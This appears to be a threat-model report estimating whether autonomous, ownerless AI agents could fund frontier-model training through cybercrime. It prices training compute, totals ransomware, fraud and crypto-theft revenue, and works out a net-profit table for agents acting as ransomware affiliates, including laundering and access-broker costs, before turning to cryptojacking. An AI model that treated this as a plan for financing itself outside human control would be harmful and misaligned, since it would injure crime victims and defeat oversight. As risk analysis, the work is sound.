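DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of cheap training. According to Introl's *DeepSeek V4*, it took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, which at about $2 an hour comes to $5.6 million. At 30% utilisation, those hours amount to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The cost is consistent with the formula, and it was low because the run used only about a seventh of GPT-4's computation.

The $5.6 million is chip hours multiplied by the rental rate. It leaves out experiments, failed runs, staff, data and buying the chips. If DeepSeek spent as much on research per dollar of final run as the three companies above, its R&D compute for V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for its reasoning model R1 covers only the further training that turned V3 into R1, so anyone starting from nothing would also have to pay for V3.

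DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, allows a more recent estimate. Training a model of this type takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to SemiAnalysis, and The Decoder reports that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about 9.7 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). On H100s running at 30% utilisation and rented for $2.35 an hour, this would take 9.1 million GPU-hours and cost $21 million. Denain and Wu's ranges for utilisation and rent give a cost of $12 million to $55 million. These figures exclude reinforcement learning.

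V4 Pro therefore took about half of GPT-4's estimated computation, although it is far more capable. Better methods and data now achieve the same ability with less computation, so a price based on an old model's FLOP will overstate what a new developer would need to spend to match that model.

With the multiplier for research, a model like V4 Pro would need $95 million to $220 million of R&D compute. That may not be enough for a near-frontier model in late 2026, since K2.6, which ranked above V4 Pro in May, is now just outside the definition. Kimi K3 has 1.75 times as many parameters as V4 Pro. If its active parameters and training text are also 1.75 times as large, which is a guess, its final run cost about $65 million and its R&D compute cost $290 million to $680 million.

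### What copying a leader saves

Ownerless agents could build on what others have already discovered. Denain and Wu write that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders by reading their papers, studying how their models behave, training on text those models have written, or concentrating on something a rival has shown to be possible. Such a company should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take up a larger share of its R&D compute.

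The evidence for this is limited. MiniMax fits the prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If copying explains the whole difference between MiniMax and OpenAI, it cuts research spending for a given final run by a little over half. But Z.ai also trails the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's, as is MiniMax's when its video models are excluded.

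The text itself would be cheap. The Decoder lists an output price of $25 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7. At that price, excluding input charges, 13 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $325,000, and answers ten times as long would cost about $3.3 million. Most of the cost of catching up is in the experiments and the final run. The cost of the final run is also the minimum for a model trained from scratch, because even a developer who copied every design decision correctly at the first attempt would still have to do the computation.

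### Further training of an open-weight model

Further training of a published model can cost from a few thousand dollars to tens of millions, depending on how much the agents want to change it.

Teaching a model the vocabulary and routines of one trade is among the cheaper kinds of training. Suppose the agents have a billion tokens of examples. Training V4 Pro on them takes six operations per token for each of its 49 billion active parameters, or 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP in total. That is about 550 GPU-hours on H100s at 15% utilisation, which costs $1,300. Memory requirements raise the minimum cost. By a common rule of thumb, adjusting every parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with half a byte for running the model at 4 bits. V4 Pro would need about 26 terabytes, the memory of 320 H100s, and renting those for one day costs $18,000. Methods that train only a small set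 of added parameters need much less memory.

Improving a model's general reasoning takes more computation. Epoch assumed that OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, needed an additional 1% to 30% of the computation used to train the models they started from. For V4 Pro, that would be 9.7 × 10^22 to 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Most of it would be reinforcement learning, so utilisation would be low. The cost would range from about $320,000, for 1% of the original computation at 20% utilisation, to $38 million, for 30% at 5% utilisation, which is more than V4 Pro's original run cost.

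R1 provides a reference point within this range. Its further training cost $294,000, about 5% of what V3 cost. The same share of V4 Pro's $21 million is about $1.1 million, not counting failed attempts. If failed attempts raise the cost in the same proportion as they do for a company's whole R&D budget, a serious improvement to V4 Pro would cost $5 million to $12 million. This last step is weaker than the rest because nobody has published an equivalent of Denain and Wu's study for further training alone.

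Open-weight developers release better models every few months, and agents could use those without paying for training. Paying for further training makes sense if the agents need an ability that the developers leave out, or if developers stop releasing open-weight models.

### Keeping pace with the leading laboratories

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

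These totals include the cost of serving customers, which ownerless agents would not need to cover. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of the year went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The same share of the third-quarter figure is $6.6 billion, or about $26 billion a year. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025. If it does the same in 2026, its R&D compute will cost about $25 billion.

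A newcomer would pay more for the same chips. Anthropic's amended share prospectus lists $5.0 billion of short-term computing power as one of the two main causes of its third-quarter loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic could sign multi-year contracts because suppliers expect it to pay for years. Its commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, now total about $895 billion. Ownerless agents would have to rely on short-term rentals.

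The cost of frontier R&D is also rising quickly. Epoch finds that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. At Anthropic's rate, the annual $26 billion would grow to more than $100 billion within a year. By the time agents had saved enough for a year of R&D at today's level, a year of frontier R&D would cost more.

Staying some months behind the leaders is much cheaper. Z.ai, which now makes the best open-weight model by Epoch's measure, spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025. Its spending was rising fast, though. Epoch puts it at $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone, which would leave about $33 million for the half-year before. The two totals may have been calculated differently, since the corresponding figures for MiniMax are $142 million for nine months and $141 million for twelve. If the $183 million is right, Z.ai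 was spending about $370 million a year by early 2025. Growth at OpenAI's rate since then, which is again a guess, would bring that to about $1.9 billion a year by late 2026.

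## Counting what cybercrime takes in

Wijk thought that a fraction of the cybercrime industry could bring AI agents billions of dollars. Checking that idea starts with the industry's gross takings, the total that victims now pay to all cybercriminals. An analyst has to add up separate figures for each type of crime, and five types are a reasonable start:

- Ransomware: criminals lock a victim's files, or copy them and threaten to publish them, and demand payment.
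- Business email fraud: a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and gets an employee to send money to the wrong account. The FBI's name for it is business email compromise.
- Investment and romance scams: a criminal persuades somebody to put money into a fake investment, or pretends to be in love and asks for money.
- Theft of cryptocurrency: a hacker takes digital coins from an exchange, another online service or a private owner.
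- Payment fraud: a criminal spends or withdraws money using somebody else's card or bank details.

### Separating revenue from cost

Most published figures for the "cost of cybercrime" include much more than what criminals receive. Suppose a company pays a $200,000 ransom, spends $500,000 rebuilding its systems and loses $1 million of sales in the meantime. Its alarmed competitors then spend $300,000 on security software. The attack has cost $2 million in total, of which the criminals received $200,000.

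In 2012, the UK Ministry of Defence asked for a more careful study of what cybercrime costs, after sceptics complained that earlier studies exaggerated the problem. The resulting paper, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, separated direct, indirect and defence costs. Their 2019 follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found that payment fraud and similar offences cost a typical citizen tens of dollars a year, newer crimes that depend entirely on computers cost tens of cents, and defending against both cost tens of dollars. Levi, a co-author, wrote after the first study that indirect and defence costs might roughly equal what criminals earn from crimes like payment fraud, and might be ten times what they earn from the newer ones. The amounts are old, but keeping them separate still matters when reading newer totals.

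*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates and puts the damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. About $100 billion of this is spending on defence, and another $125 billion is what businesses spend on recovering from attacks. That leaves about $275 billion that could have reached criminals. The amount they received is probably lower, because the UK business survey behind part of the estimate counts some repairs as direct costs.

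Claims of several trillion dollars are even further from criminal revenue. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published three models in 2018 that gave $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues explain that the first two add up what the world would lose if attackers succeeded against everything exposed to them, however unlikely that is. The second treats every asset as exposed, which RAND acknowledged would include a cornfield. The third takes the share of revenue that companies lost in about 900 recorded incidents, most of them unusually expensive, and applies it to whole industries. Its $22.5 trillion is about 22% of the world's annual output. RAND was estimating how much was at risk, so people who quote its figures as actual losses are misusing them. The security firm eSentire put the cost of cybercrime in 2024 at $9.5 trillion without publishing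 a method.

None of these totals should be used to estimate what agents could earn. Figures for money that victims actually handed over come from three kinds of source.

### Tracing payments on the blockchain

Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger called a blockchain. The company Chainalysis uses these ledgers to identify addresses that belong to criminals and add up what those addresses receive. The method suits ransomware because victims pay almost entirely in Bitcoin. The main gap is that a payment counts only after somebody has linked the receiving address to a criminal group, which can take months. Payments in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide its users' transactions, are also much harder to trace.

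Traced totals therefore start too low and rise later. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, Chainalysis first counted $813 million in ransomware payments for 2024, then raised that about 10%, to $892 million. It has traced about $820 million for 2025 and expects the total to reach $900 million.

A common error is to compare a year's first count with an earlier year's count that has already been revised upward. The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* reports a fall of about 8%, but this compares the first count for 2025 with the revised count for 2024. The first counts rose slightly, from $813 million for 2024 to $820 million for 2025. If the 2025 total reaches $900 million, payments will not have fallen. Figures for part of 2026 need an even larger allowance for upward revision, because investigators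 have had less time to identify the addresses.

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) provides a partial check on the traced total, because it collects the reports that American banks and other financial firms file about suspicious payments. Its *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) counts about $1.1 billion in ransomware payments for 2023 and $734 million for 2024. These figures leave out payments that financial firms didn't notice or report, but include attempted payments, so they could be too low or too high. They are also hard to reconcile with each other. FinCEN gives "more than $2.1 billion" for 2022 to 2024, but it also says that payments rose 77% from 2022 to 2023, which implies about $620 million for 2022 and nearly $2.5 billion for all three years. FinCEN's figures shouldn't be added to the traced total, since many of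 the payments are the same.

A typical ransom is much smaller than the figures people quote. The $734 million in FinCEN's data for 2024 came from 1,476 incidents, an average of about $500,000 each, and the median payment was $155,257. Rohlf's average of $5 million for the same year is ten times FinCEN's average and more than 30 times its median. Multiplying a number of attacks by $5 million will therefore greatly overestimate criminal income.

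The total for stolen cryptocurrency also comes from tracing. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports that Chainalysis counted more than $3.4 billion stolen in 2025, about 59% of it by North Korea. One very large theft can make up much of a year's total, so doubling a half-year figure is an unreliable way to estimate the full year.

### Why the largest cryptocurrency figures are not income

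Chainalysis also publishes a much larger figure for 2025, $154 billion in "illicit" cryptocurrency volume. This is the value that reached addresses Chainalysis classes as illicit, and sanctioned entities moved much of it. If a sanctioned company accepts cryptocurrency for an ordinary shipment of goods, the payment adds to the total even though nobody has lost money to a criminal. The figure is useful for studying sanctions evasion, but it doesn't measure what victims pay.

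Figures for money laundering have a different problem, because they can count the same money more than once. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that cryptocurrency laundering passed $82 billion in 2025. If a thief sends $1 million through four laundering services in turn, their flows total $4 million, though the thief took only $1 million. Launderers also handle money from crimes that don't involve computers, such as drug sales.

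### Adding up complaints to the police

Most victims of scams and email fraud pay by bank transfer or through an ordinary cryptocurrency exchange, and the best totals come from victims' reports. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from people and businesses, mostly in the United States. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, up from $16.6 billion in 2024, according to SecurityWeek. Fraud accounted for 85% of the losses, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

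The figures by type below come from the FBI, except the one for ransomware, which comes from CyberScoop.

| Type of crime | Losses reported to the FBI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion |
| Business email fraud | $3.0 billion |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.1 billion |
| Romance scams | $929 million |
| Card and cheque fraud | $282 million |
| Ransomware | $32 million |

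Reported losses from investment scams grew by about a third in a year, while those from business email fraud grew by about a tenth. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) puts 2024 losses at $6.5 billion for investment scams and $2.7 billion for business email fraud.

The ransomware figure shows how badly complaint totals can undercount. Chainalysis traced 25 times as much in the same year. The FBI's figure covers mainly one country, but that can't explain most of the difference, since FinCEN's count for 2024 is also American and is more than 20 times the FBI's. Many companies that pay a ransom evidently don't report it to IC3. The card fraud figure is probably far too low as well, because people whose cards are misused usually complain to their bank instead.

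Complaint totals can also be too high. IC3 doesn't verify most of the losses, and some victims get their money back. Lukosiute and colleagues note that an FBI team freezes or recovers about 70% of the money in certain business email cases within the United States, although the team handles only a small part of the total.

Estimating a world total from the FBI's figures requires adjusting for other countries and for unreported crimes. The world's economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one, so if losses are proportional to output, the world's losses are 3.8 times as large. According to a former head of IC3, it heard from only 10% to 12% of American victims in 2016. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied the 2024 total by 3.8 and then by 10, which gave $631 billion. They also tried a reporting rate of 90%, which gave about $70 billion.

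The factor of ten is almost certainly too large to apply to money lost. It comes from the share of victims who report, and people who lose a lot are more likely to report than people who lose $50. Applying it to business email fraud alone would give $116 billion a year, while Lukosiute and colleagues' own figures imply only about $75 billion in direct costs to businesses and institutions from all cybercrime. A milder assumption is that victims report half of the money they lose, which means multiplying the FBI's figure by 7.6 in all. Nobody has measured the share of losses that victims report, so 7.6 is a judgement.

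On this assumption, investment and romance scams take in about $72 billion a year worldwide. Estimates of what scam centres earn offer a rough check on this figure. Scam centres are compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups hold large numbers of people and force them to defraud strangers online. The United Nations estimated that such groups take in $27.4 to $36.5 billion a year, and the United States Institute of Peace put the worldwide figure at $63.9 billion. The second figure equals the yearly total for 500,000 workers who each bring in $350 a day, but Lukosiute and colleagues couldn't find where the $350 came from. Their own range is $35 to $111 billion. The upper end assumes that 370,000 workers all meet a quota of $25,000 a month, although quotas are used to threaten workers and don't record what they bring in. The $72 billion estimate falls inside this range, which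 gives it mild support, since not all scammers work in these centres.

Many victims of investment scams pay in cryptocurrency, so the same payment can appear in both the FBI's total and a tracing company's count of scam income. An estimate should use only one of these figures to avoid counting payments twice.

### Extrapolating from surveys

Surveys avoid the problem of unreported crime by asking a random sample of people or companies what they lost. Lukosiute and colleagues prefer them to complaint data for this reason. However, a survey that counts victims well can still estimate their losses very badly.

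Survey estimates of cybercrime losses are unreliable because a few victims lose most of the money. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a survey of 1,000 people in a country of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so a single person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. The claim might be mistaken, exaggerated or invented, and researchers usually can't check. These errors don't cancel out, because people can report losses that are far too high but can't report losses below zero.

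In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, the researchers threw out two answers from a sample of about 5,000. Keeping both would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate and tripled it. The commission's estimates went from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. It is hard to believe that actual crime changed that much.

Florêncio and Herley suggest comparing the average loss with the median. A large gap means the total depends on a handful of answers, and they would discard any survey that doesn't publish enough to make the comparison. A large survey can still give a rough upper figure where better data don't exist, as with payment fraud, so their conclusion that cybercrime surveys deserve no trust at all is too strong to apply for every purpose.

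The best available survey for this is one that Herley himself later helped to write. In 2020 Breen, Herley and Redmiles asked about 10,000 American adults about six types of cybercrime. Of these, 1.082% had lost money to bank or card fraud, and the average loss was $3,546, or $38.37 for every adult in the country. Lukosiute and colleagues supply the figures needed to scale this up:

$38.37 × 267 million adults × 1.25 for inflation × 3.8 for the rest of the world = $49 billion

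The result fits the "tens of dollars" per citizen that Anderson and colleagues found for payment fraud and similar offences. But it comes from only about 108 people who said they had lost money. Each dollar of reported loss adds about $127,000 to the world total, so one false claim of $50,000 would add more than $6 billion.

Lukosiute and colleagues also use this survey to estimate that individuals lose $200 billion to all kinds of cybercrime. They divide the losses from the six types by the share of individual cybercrime that those types represent. Their table lists that share as 14%, but the calculation printed beside it uses 30%. The result is $207 billion with 30% and $444 billion with 14%. The choice of share can therefore more than double the estimate, even if everyone in the survey told the truth.

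### A table of gross takings

The low figures in the table include only money that Chainalysis traced or that victims reported to the FBI, so they are close to a minimum, apart from money that victims later recovered. The high figures are scaled up to cover the whole world.

The high figure for ransomware is FinCEN's 2024 count multiplied by 3.8. It is probably too high, because American companies are likely to pay more than their share of the world's ransoms. The high figure for stolen cryptocurrency allows for a later upward revision of 10%, the same as Chainalysis made to its 2024 ransomware figure.

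The range for payment fraud is so wide that it does little to narrow an estimate. An analyst who totals all five types should do so both with and without payment fraud. Without it, the range is about $17 billion to $102 billion, and most of the money at either end comes from investment and romance scams. The high total with payment fraud is close to Chainalysis' $154 billion of illicit volume, but only by coincidence.

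The table leaves out fake technical support and several smaller kinds of fraud. All amounts are per year.

| Type of crime | Low | Basis | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | $0.8 billion | Traced, 2025 | $2.8 billion | FinCEN, 2024, × 3.8 |
| Business email fraud | $3.0 billion | FBI, 2025 | $23 billion | FBI × 7.6 |
| Investment and romance scams | $9.5 billion | FBI, 2025 | $72 billion | FBI × 7.6 |
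| Theft of cryptocurrency | $3.4 billion | Traced, 2025 | $3.7 billion | Traced + 10% |
| Payment fraud | $0.3 billion | FBI, 2025 | $49 billion | Survey of 2020, scaled up |
| Total | $17 billion | | $151 billion | |

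## Subtracting what criminals pay out

The net fraction is the share of gross takings that remains as profit. A criminal who collects $100 and keeps $40 after expenses has a net fraction of 40%. Ransomware is the best crime for estimating this fraction because leaks have exposed the internal records of two large groups, Conti and LockBit, and researchers can trace most ransoms on the blockchain.

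The calculation should start from the ransoms victims paid, not the amounts attackers demanded. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) puts the gap between the two at 53% in the second half of 2024, so starting from demands would roughly double the estimated income before any deductions.

### The operator's commission

An affiliate attacks companies with ransomware that belongs to another group, the operator, and pays the operator a share of each ransom. LockBit, one such operator, advertises a share of 20%. In May 2025 a hacker published records from its affiliate website covering December 2024 to April 2025, which let researchers check that figure. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) traced the payments and found that the operator received 19% to 20%. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* (Gray, Manatova and colleagues) matched $466,143 in commissions to $2,455,578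 in ransoms, a share of 19%.

Other groups are less consistent. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) studied about $917 million in likely ransom payments and identified a split in about two-thirds of them. Affiliates of LockBit and DarkSide typically kept more than 80%. Press reports had put the share for NetWalker's affiliates at 80% to 90%, but in the payments studied it ranged from 50% to 95%. Affiliates also tended to keep a larger share of larger ransoms.

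The best source on Conti is *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023), which found that Conti's operators took 5% to 40% of ransom payments, most often 20%. The operators of Ryuk, Conti's predecessor, took 10% to 50%, most often 35%. Each range comes from only 17 payment addresses.

The commission is a cost only when it goes to somebody else. If agents both supplied the ransomware and carried out the attacks, the commission would just move between them, and an analyst should subtract the operator's running costs instead.

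### Buying access to victims

Some affiliates break into companies themselves. Others pay an access broker, a hacker who sells entry to networks already broken into. The Record reports that Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to brokers in 2025, or 1.7% of the $820 million it traced in ransoms. BeInCrypto notes that some of the $14 million was unrelated to ransomware, since brokers also trade among themselves and sell to criminals with other aims. But an affiliate who bought every entry would spend more than 1.7% of their ransom income, because the ransom total includes attacks by people who paid no broker.

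The average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to The Record. SANS, a security training organisation, gives $671 for 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports a higher average from the security firm Rapid7, just over $2,700 for late 2024.

DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* reports that typical access still sells for hundreds to a few thousand dollars. Rapid7's average access price for 2025 is $113,275, which would make access one of an affiliate's largest costs, but DarkOwl attributes that average to a few enormous listings for high-revenue companies. ZeroFox (2026) thinks brokers increasingly sell valuable access in private, so public prices may understate the price of access to the best targets.

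Most victims don't pay, so each ransom has to cover the cost of several break-ins. The LockBit records contain 118 confirmed victims and 18 payments, which is between six and seven victims per payment. Buying access to that many victims would cost about $2,900 at $439 each, or $17,700 at $2,700 each. LockBit's average ransom was about $136,000, so access would take 2% to 13% of it. At SANS' price of $671, access would take about 3%.

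Small operations would fare worse. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports a median ransom of nearly $60,000 in 2025. An affiliate whose ransoms averaged that much would spend 5% to 30% of the ransom money on access.

### Wages and servers at Conti

In February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher published more than 168,000 of Conti's internal messages, covering 20 months. Gray and colleagues extracted the Bitcoin addresses, used the conversations to work out what each was for, and added up the payments. They also traced money backwards to find ransoms that the messages didn't mention.

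| Conti | Amount | Share of traced ransoms |
|---|---|---|
| Ransoms traced | $77.9 million | 100% |
| Salaries | $21.9 million | 28% |
| Salaries and reimbursements mixed | $5.4 million | 7% |
| Reimbursements for tools and services | $3.8 million | 5% |
| Total expenses | $31.2 million | 40% |

The 40% is probably too high, because the researchers most likely missed a large part of Conti's ransoms. Chainalysis counted $180 million in ransoms for Conti in 2021 alone, and the same expenses are only 17% of that. The $77.9 million that the researchers traced also includes the affiliates' share. If Conti had kept only its usual 20% of that, it would have had $15.6 million, half of what it spent. Some leftover Ryuk money helped to fund the group, which may explain part of the shortfall.

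On these figures, running a ransomware operation costs 17% to 40% of the ransoms, so agents that worked without an operator would not simply save the 20% commission. Subtracting both the commission and the operator's payroll counts the same cost twice, because the operator pays its staff out of the commission.

One of Conti's managers listed 81 people with a combined payroll of $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. The list covered only part of the organisation, since the $21.9 million in salaries works out at about $1.1 million a month.

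Ransoms per member are a poor guide to what members earned. Dividing Chainalysis' $180 million in ransoms by the 463 user names in the main chat system gives about $390,000 per name, but the people on the manager's list averaged about $22,000 a year. Among members whose addresses the researchers could identify, the best paid received $1.2 million, the second $470,000 and the fifth $98,000, though these totals are incomplete.

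### How few affiliates get paid

The LockBit records show even greater inequality. Of 75 registered users, 54 prepared at least one attack and 10 received a ransom. One payment of $2.1 million made up 86% of the total, and the other 17 averaged about $21,000. The 75 users averaged about $33,000 each before commission for just over four months' work, but most received nothing. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware*, drawing on the same leak, similarly reports only two or three highly active affiliates.

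Leaked records can also miss the largest payment. Castaño and colleagues found that the addresses in LockBit's negotiation chats had received 6.77 bitcoins, about $640,000 at the average price implied by the commissions. Gray and colleagues' total is nearly four times as large, mainly because it includes the $2.1 million ransom, which they calculated from the commission because the leak cut off that negotiation before its end. Castaño and colleagues also recorded about 4.3 bitcoins in commissions that they couldn't match to any chat. At a 20% commission rate, those imply about 21 bitcoins in ransoms, or $2 million. ITPro's *LockBit data dump reveals a treasure trove of intel* reports that the security firm Trellix counted 18 payments worth $2.34 million.

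LockBit was weakened during these months because police had seized its servers in February 2024. Gray and colleagues calculate from police data that 41% of its affiliates had received money before the seizure, compared with 13% afterwards. The later figures may therefore be too pessimistic for an affiliate of a healthy group.

Income is also concentrated in a few groups. Conti and NetWalker account for 47% of the payment addresses that Cable and colleagues collected. That overstates their share, because the researchers found many of the addresses by following a negotiator who handled a large part of Conti's ransoms. But the same study found that Conti, Ryuk, Black Basta and Akira sent money to many of the same places, so counting group names overstates the number of independent earners.

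Multiplying the average income per criminal by the number of ownerless agents therefore gives a misleading forecast of their income. A fleet that failed to win the occasional very large ransom would earn far less.

### The laundering discount

The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* reports Chainalysis' estimate that cryptocurrency laundering grew from $10 billion in 2020 to $82 billion in 2025. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the 2025 total, and Bloomberg Government reports that they used nearly 1,800 active wallets.

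These figures measure how much money launderers handle, not what they charge. The Chinese-language networks' 20% is a market share, not a fee. Likewise, the 10% to 15% in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* is the share of ransomware money that used to pass through mixing services, one type of launderer.

Evidence about the discount is indirect. ForkLog reports that some services knowingly buy illegal cryptocurrency below its market price, so some criminals accept a loss. Others may lose little if they can sell through centralised exchanges, the ordinary companies where people buy and sell cryptocurrency. There they pay a trading fee and risk having their account frozen. In 2024, 39% of ransomware money went to centralised exchanges, and Castaño and colleagues found that 26% of the money in LockBit's chat addresses went to exchanges immediately.

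The worked example below assumes discounts of 5%, 15% and 30%. An analyst who has actual fees should use those instead.

### Seizures, freezes and dishonest partners

Criminals can also lose money after receiving it. In the February 2024 action against LockBit, police seized 34 servers and 200 cryptocurrency accounts. Tether, which issues a digital coin tied to the dollar, has frozen addresses linked to scams and sanctions evasion. The FBI recovers some of the money stolen through email fraud.

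Criminals also lose income when their partners steal from them. In early 2024 the operators of ALPHV/BlackCat, one of the highest-earning ransomware groups of 2023, closed the business and kept money they owed to others, which is known as an exit scam. Under most arrangements the victim pays the operator first, so an affiliate has to trust the operator to pass on its share. LockBit lets affiliates collect the ransom themselves, which reduces this risk.

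None of these cases gives an annual loss rate, but an analyst can estimate one from how much money is at risk and how often it disappears. If a partner always holds one month's income and vanishes with it once a year, the loss is one-twelfth of annual income, or about 8%. The example uses 8% as its middle figure, with a low of 2% and a high of 20%.

When a takedown reduces a group's future business, the lost income should not be subtracted from gross takings, which already exclude money that victims never paid. For example, LockBit's receipts fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024, and a further deduction would count that loss twice.

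Criminals may also have to wait before they can spend their income. Chainalysis found that ransomware criminals were leaving more money in their own wallets than ever, and thought the criminals were unsure where they could safely send it. An agent in that position couldn't yet use its money to rent chips.

### What changes for an AI agent

An agent draws no wage but needs inference, and the LockBit records allow a rough comparison of that cost with the ransoms. Replacing each of the 54 users who prepared attacks with one copy of an agent, running nonstop for the 132 days in the records, would take about 171,000 agent-hours. That would cost $26,000, or 1% of the ransoms, at $0.15 an hour on a full server, and $258,000, or 11%, at the API price of $1.51 an hour. If it took five copies to match one human affiliate, the full-server total would rise to 5% of the ransoms.

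The remaining expense is servers and tools. Conti's reimbursements give a rough estimate of it. They equaled 2% of the $180 million that Chainalysis counted, or 5% of the traced ransoms. Including payments that mixed reimbursements with salaries raises the 5% to 12%. These were the operator's expenses, so they may overstate what an affiliate needs to spend.

Agents would still depend on people to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, because somebody has to hold the bank account. Like human criminals, agents couldn't take a dishonest launderer to court, but they also couldn't rely on knowing the launderer personally or threatening violence, as some human criminals can. They might get some protection from the marketplaces where launderers advertise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Money Launderers Drive Global Ecosystem Worth $82bn* describes customer reviews and escrow, in which the marketplace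 holds the payment during a deal, but escrow doesn't help if the marketplace disappears.

Paying suppliers directly in cryptocurrency would avoid part of the laundering discount. Access brokers, ransomware operators and some resellers of closed models already accept it, and the agent Automaton pays its bills this way. But these are small purchases. A company with thousands of AI chips might refuse an anonymous customer, or coins that a tracing firm has linked to a ransom.

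### From $100 million to a net figure

Suppose agents working as ransomware affiliates collect $100 million. The low case uses Ryuk's most common commission and the highest costs found above. The high case uses Conti's smallest commission and the lowest costs. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross takings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Operator's commission (35%, 20%, 5%) | −35.0 | −20.0 | −5.0 |
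| Access to victims | −13.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Inference | −11.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |
| Servers and tools | −12.0 | −5.0 | −2.0 |
| Left before laundering | 29.0 | 67.0 | 90.0 |
| Laundering discount (30%, 15%, 5%) | −8.7 | −10.1 | −4.5 |
| Seized, frozen or stolen (20%, 8%, 2%) | −4.1 | −4.6 | −1.7 |
| Net profit | 16.2 | 52.4 | 83.8 |

The net fraction is therefore 52%, with a range of 16% to 84%. Both ends of the range are unlikely because they require every cost to be high or every cost to be low. The commission makes the largest difference in the middle case, followed by the laundering discount, which is one of the least certain figures.

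The last two percentages apply only to the money left at that stage. Deducting 15% for laundering from the original $100 million would overstate the middle case's laundering loss by about $5 million, because the operator and the access broker have already received their shares and pay to launder them themselves.

The table also assumes that the agents pay for inference, servers and tools directly in cryptocurrency. If they had to launder that money first, the middle figure would fall to about $50 million. If they could spend all their profit in cryptocurrency without a discount, it would rise to about $62 million.

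The lowest estimate for the cost of the R&D compute needed for a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro is $95 million. Gross takings of $100 million appear to cover this, but the high net figure is $11 million short, and the middle one covers little more than half.

These fractions come from ransomware and fit other crimes less well. A fraudster who poses as a supplier pays no commission to a ransomware operator, but often receives the money by bank transfer, which requires an account in somebody's name and can be reversed by a bank. The 52% is therefore probably too high for business email fraud and for investment scams paid by bank transfer. Thieves who take cryptocurrency from an exchange also avoid the commission, but they have to launder very large sums while tracing firms watch, so North Korea's losses are a better guide for them than LockBit's.

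## Valuing stolen computing power

Agents could use a stolen machine to mine cryptocurrency or to run AI models. The values of these two uses can differ 50-fold for the same machine, so an analyst should estimate them separately before deciding which to count.

### What stolen machines earn by mining

In cryptocurrency mining, computers race to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the latest transactions to the currency's ledger and receives new coins. Most miners join a pool, which divides its winnings among members according to the work each has done. Cryptojacking is mining on other people's computers without permission, which leaves the owners to pay for the electricity. Cryptojackers often use a botnet, a large set of infected computers under one controller.

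*Botcoin* (2014), by Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues, was the first large-scale study of botnets that mined Bitcoin. The researchers collected about 2,000 malicious programs, identified the addresses that received the proceeds, and added up the payments from mining pools. Patringenaru (2014), in *Using Stolen Computer Processing Cycles to Mine Bitcoin*, puts the total for ten operations at 4,500 bitcoins or more over two years, worth about $118,000 at the exchange rates of the time.

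Huang and colleagues calculated that the amount an ordinary computer could earn from mining fell from $0.20 to $0.002 a day during those years. The income of one botnet, BMControl, fell from $300 to $30 a day. Bitcoin pays out a roughly fixed number of coins, which miners share in proportion to their speed, so ordinary computers earned much less once owners of purpose-built chips had taken over mining. A million infected computers mining every day would earn $73 million a year at the first rate and $730,000 at the second.

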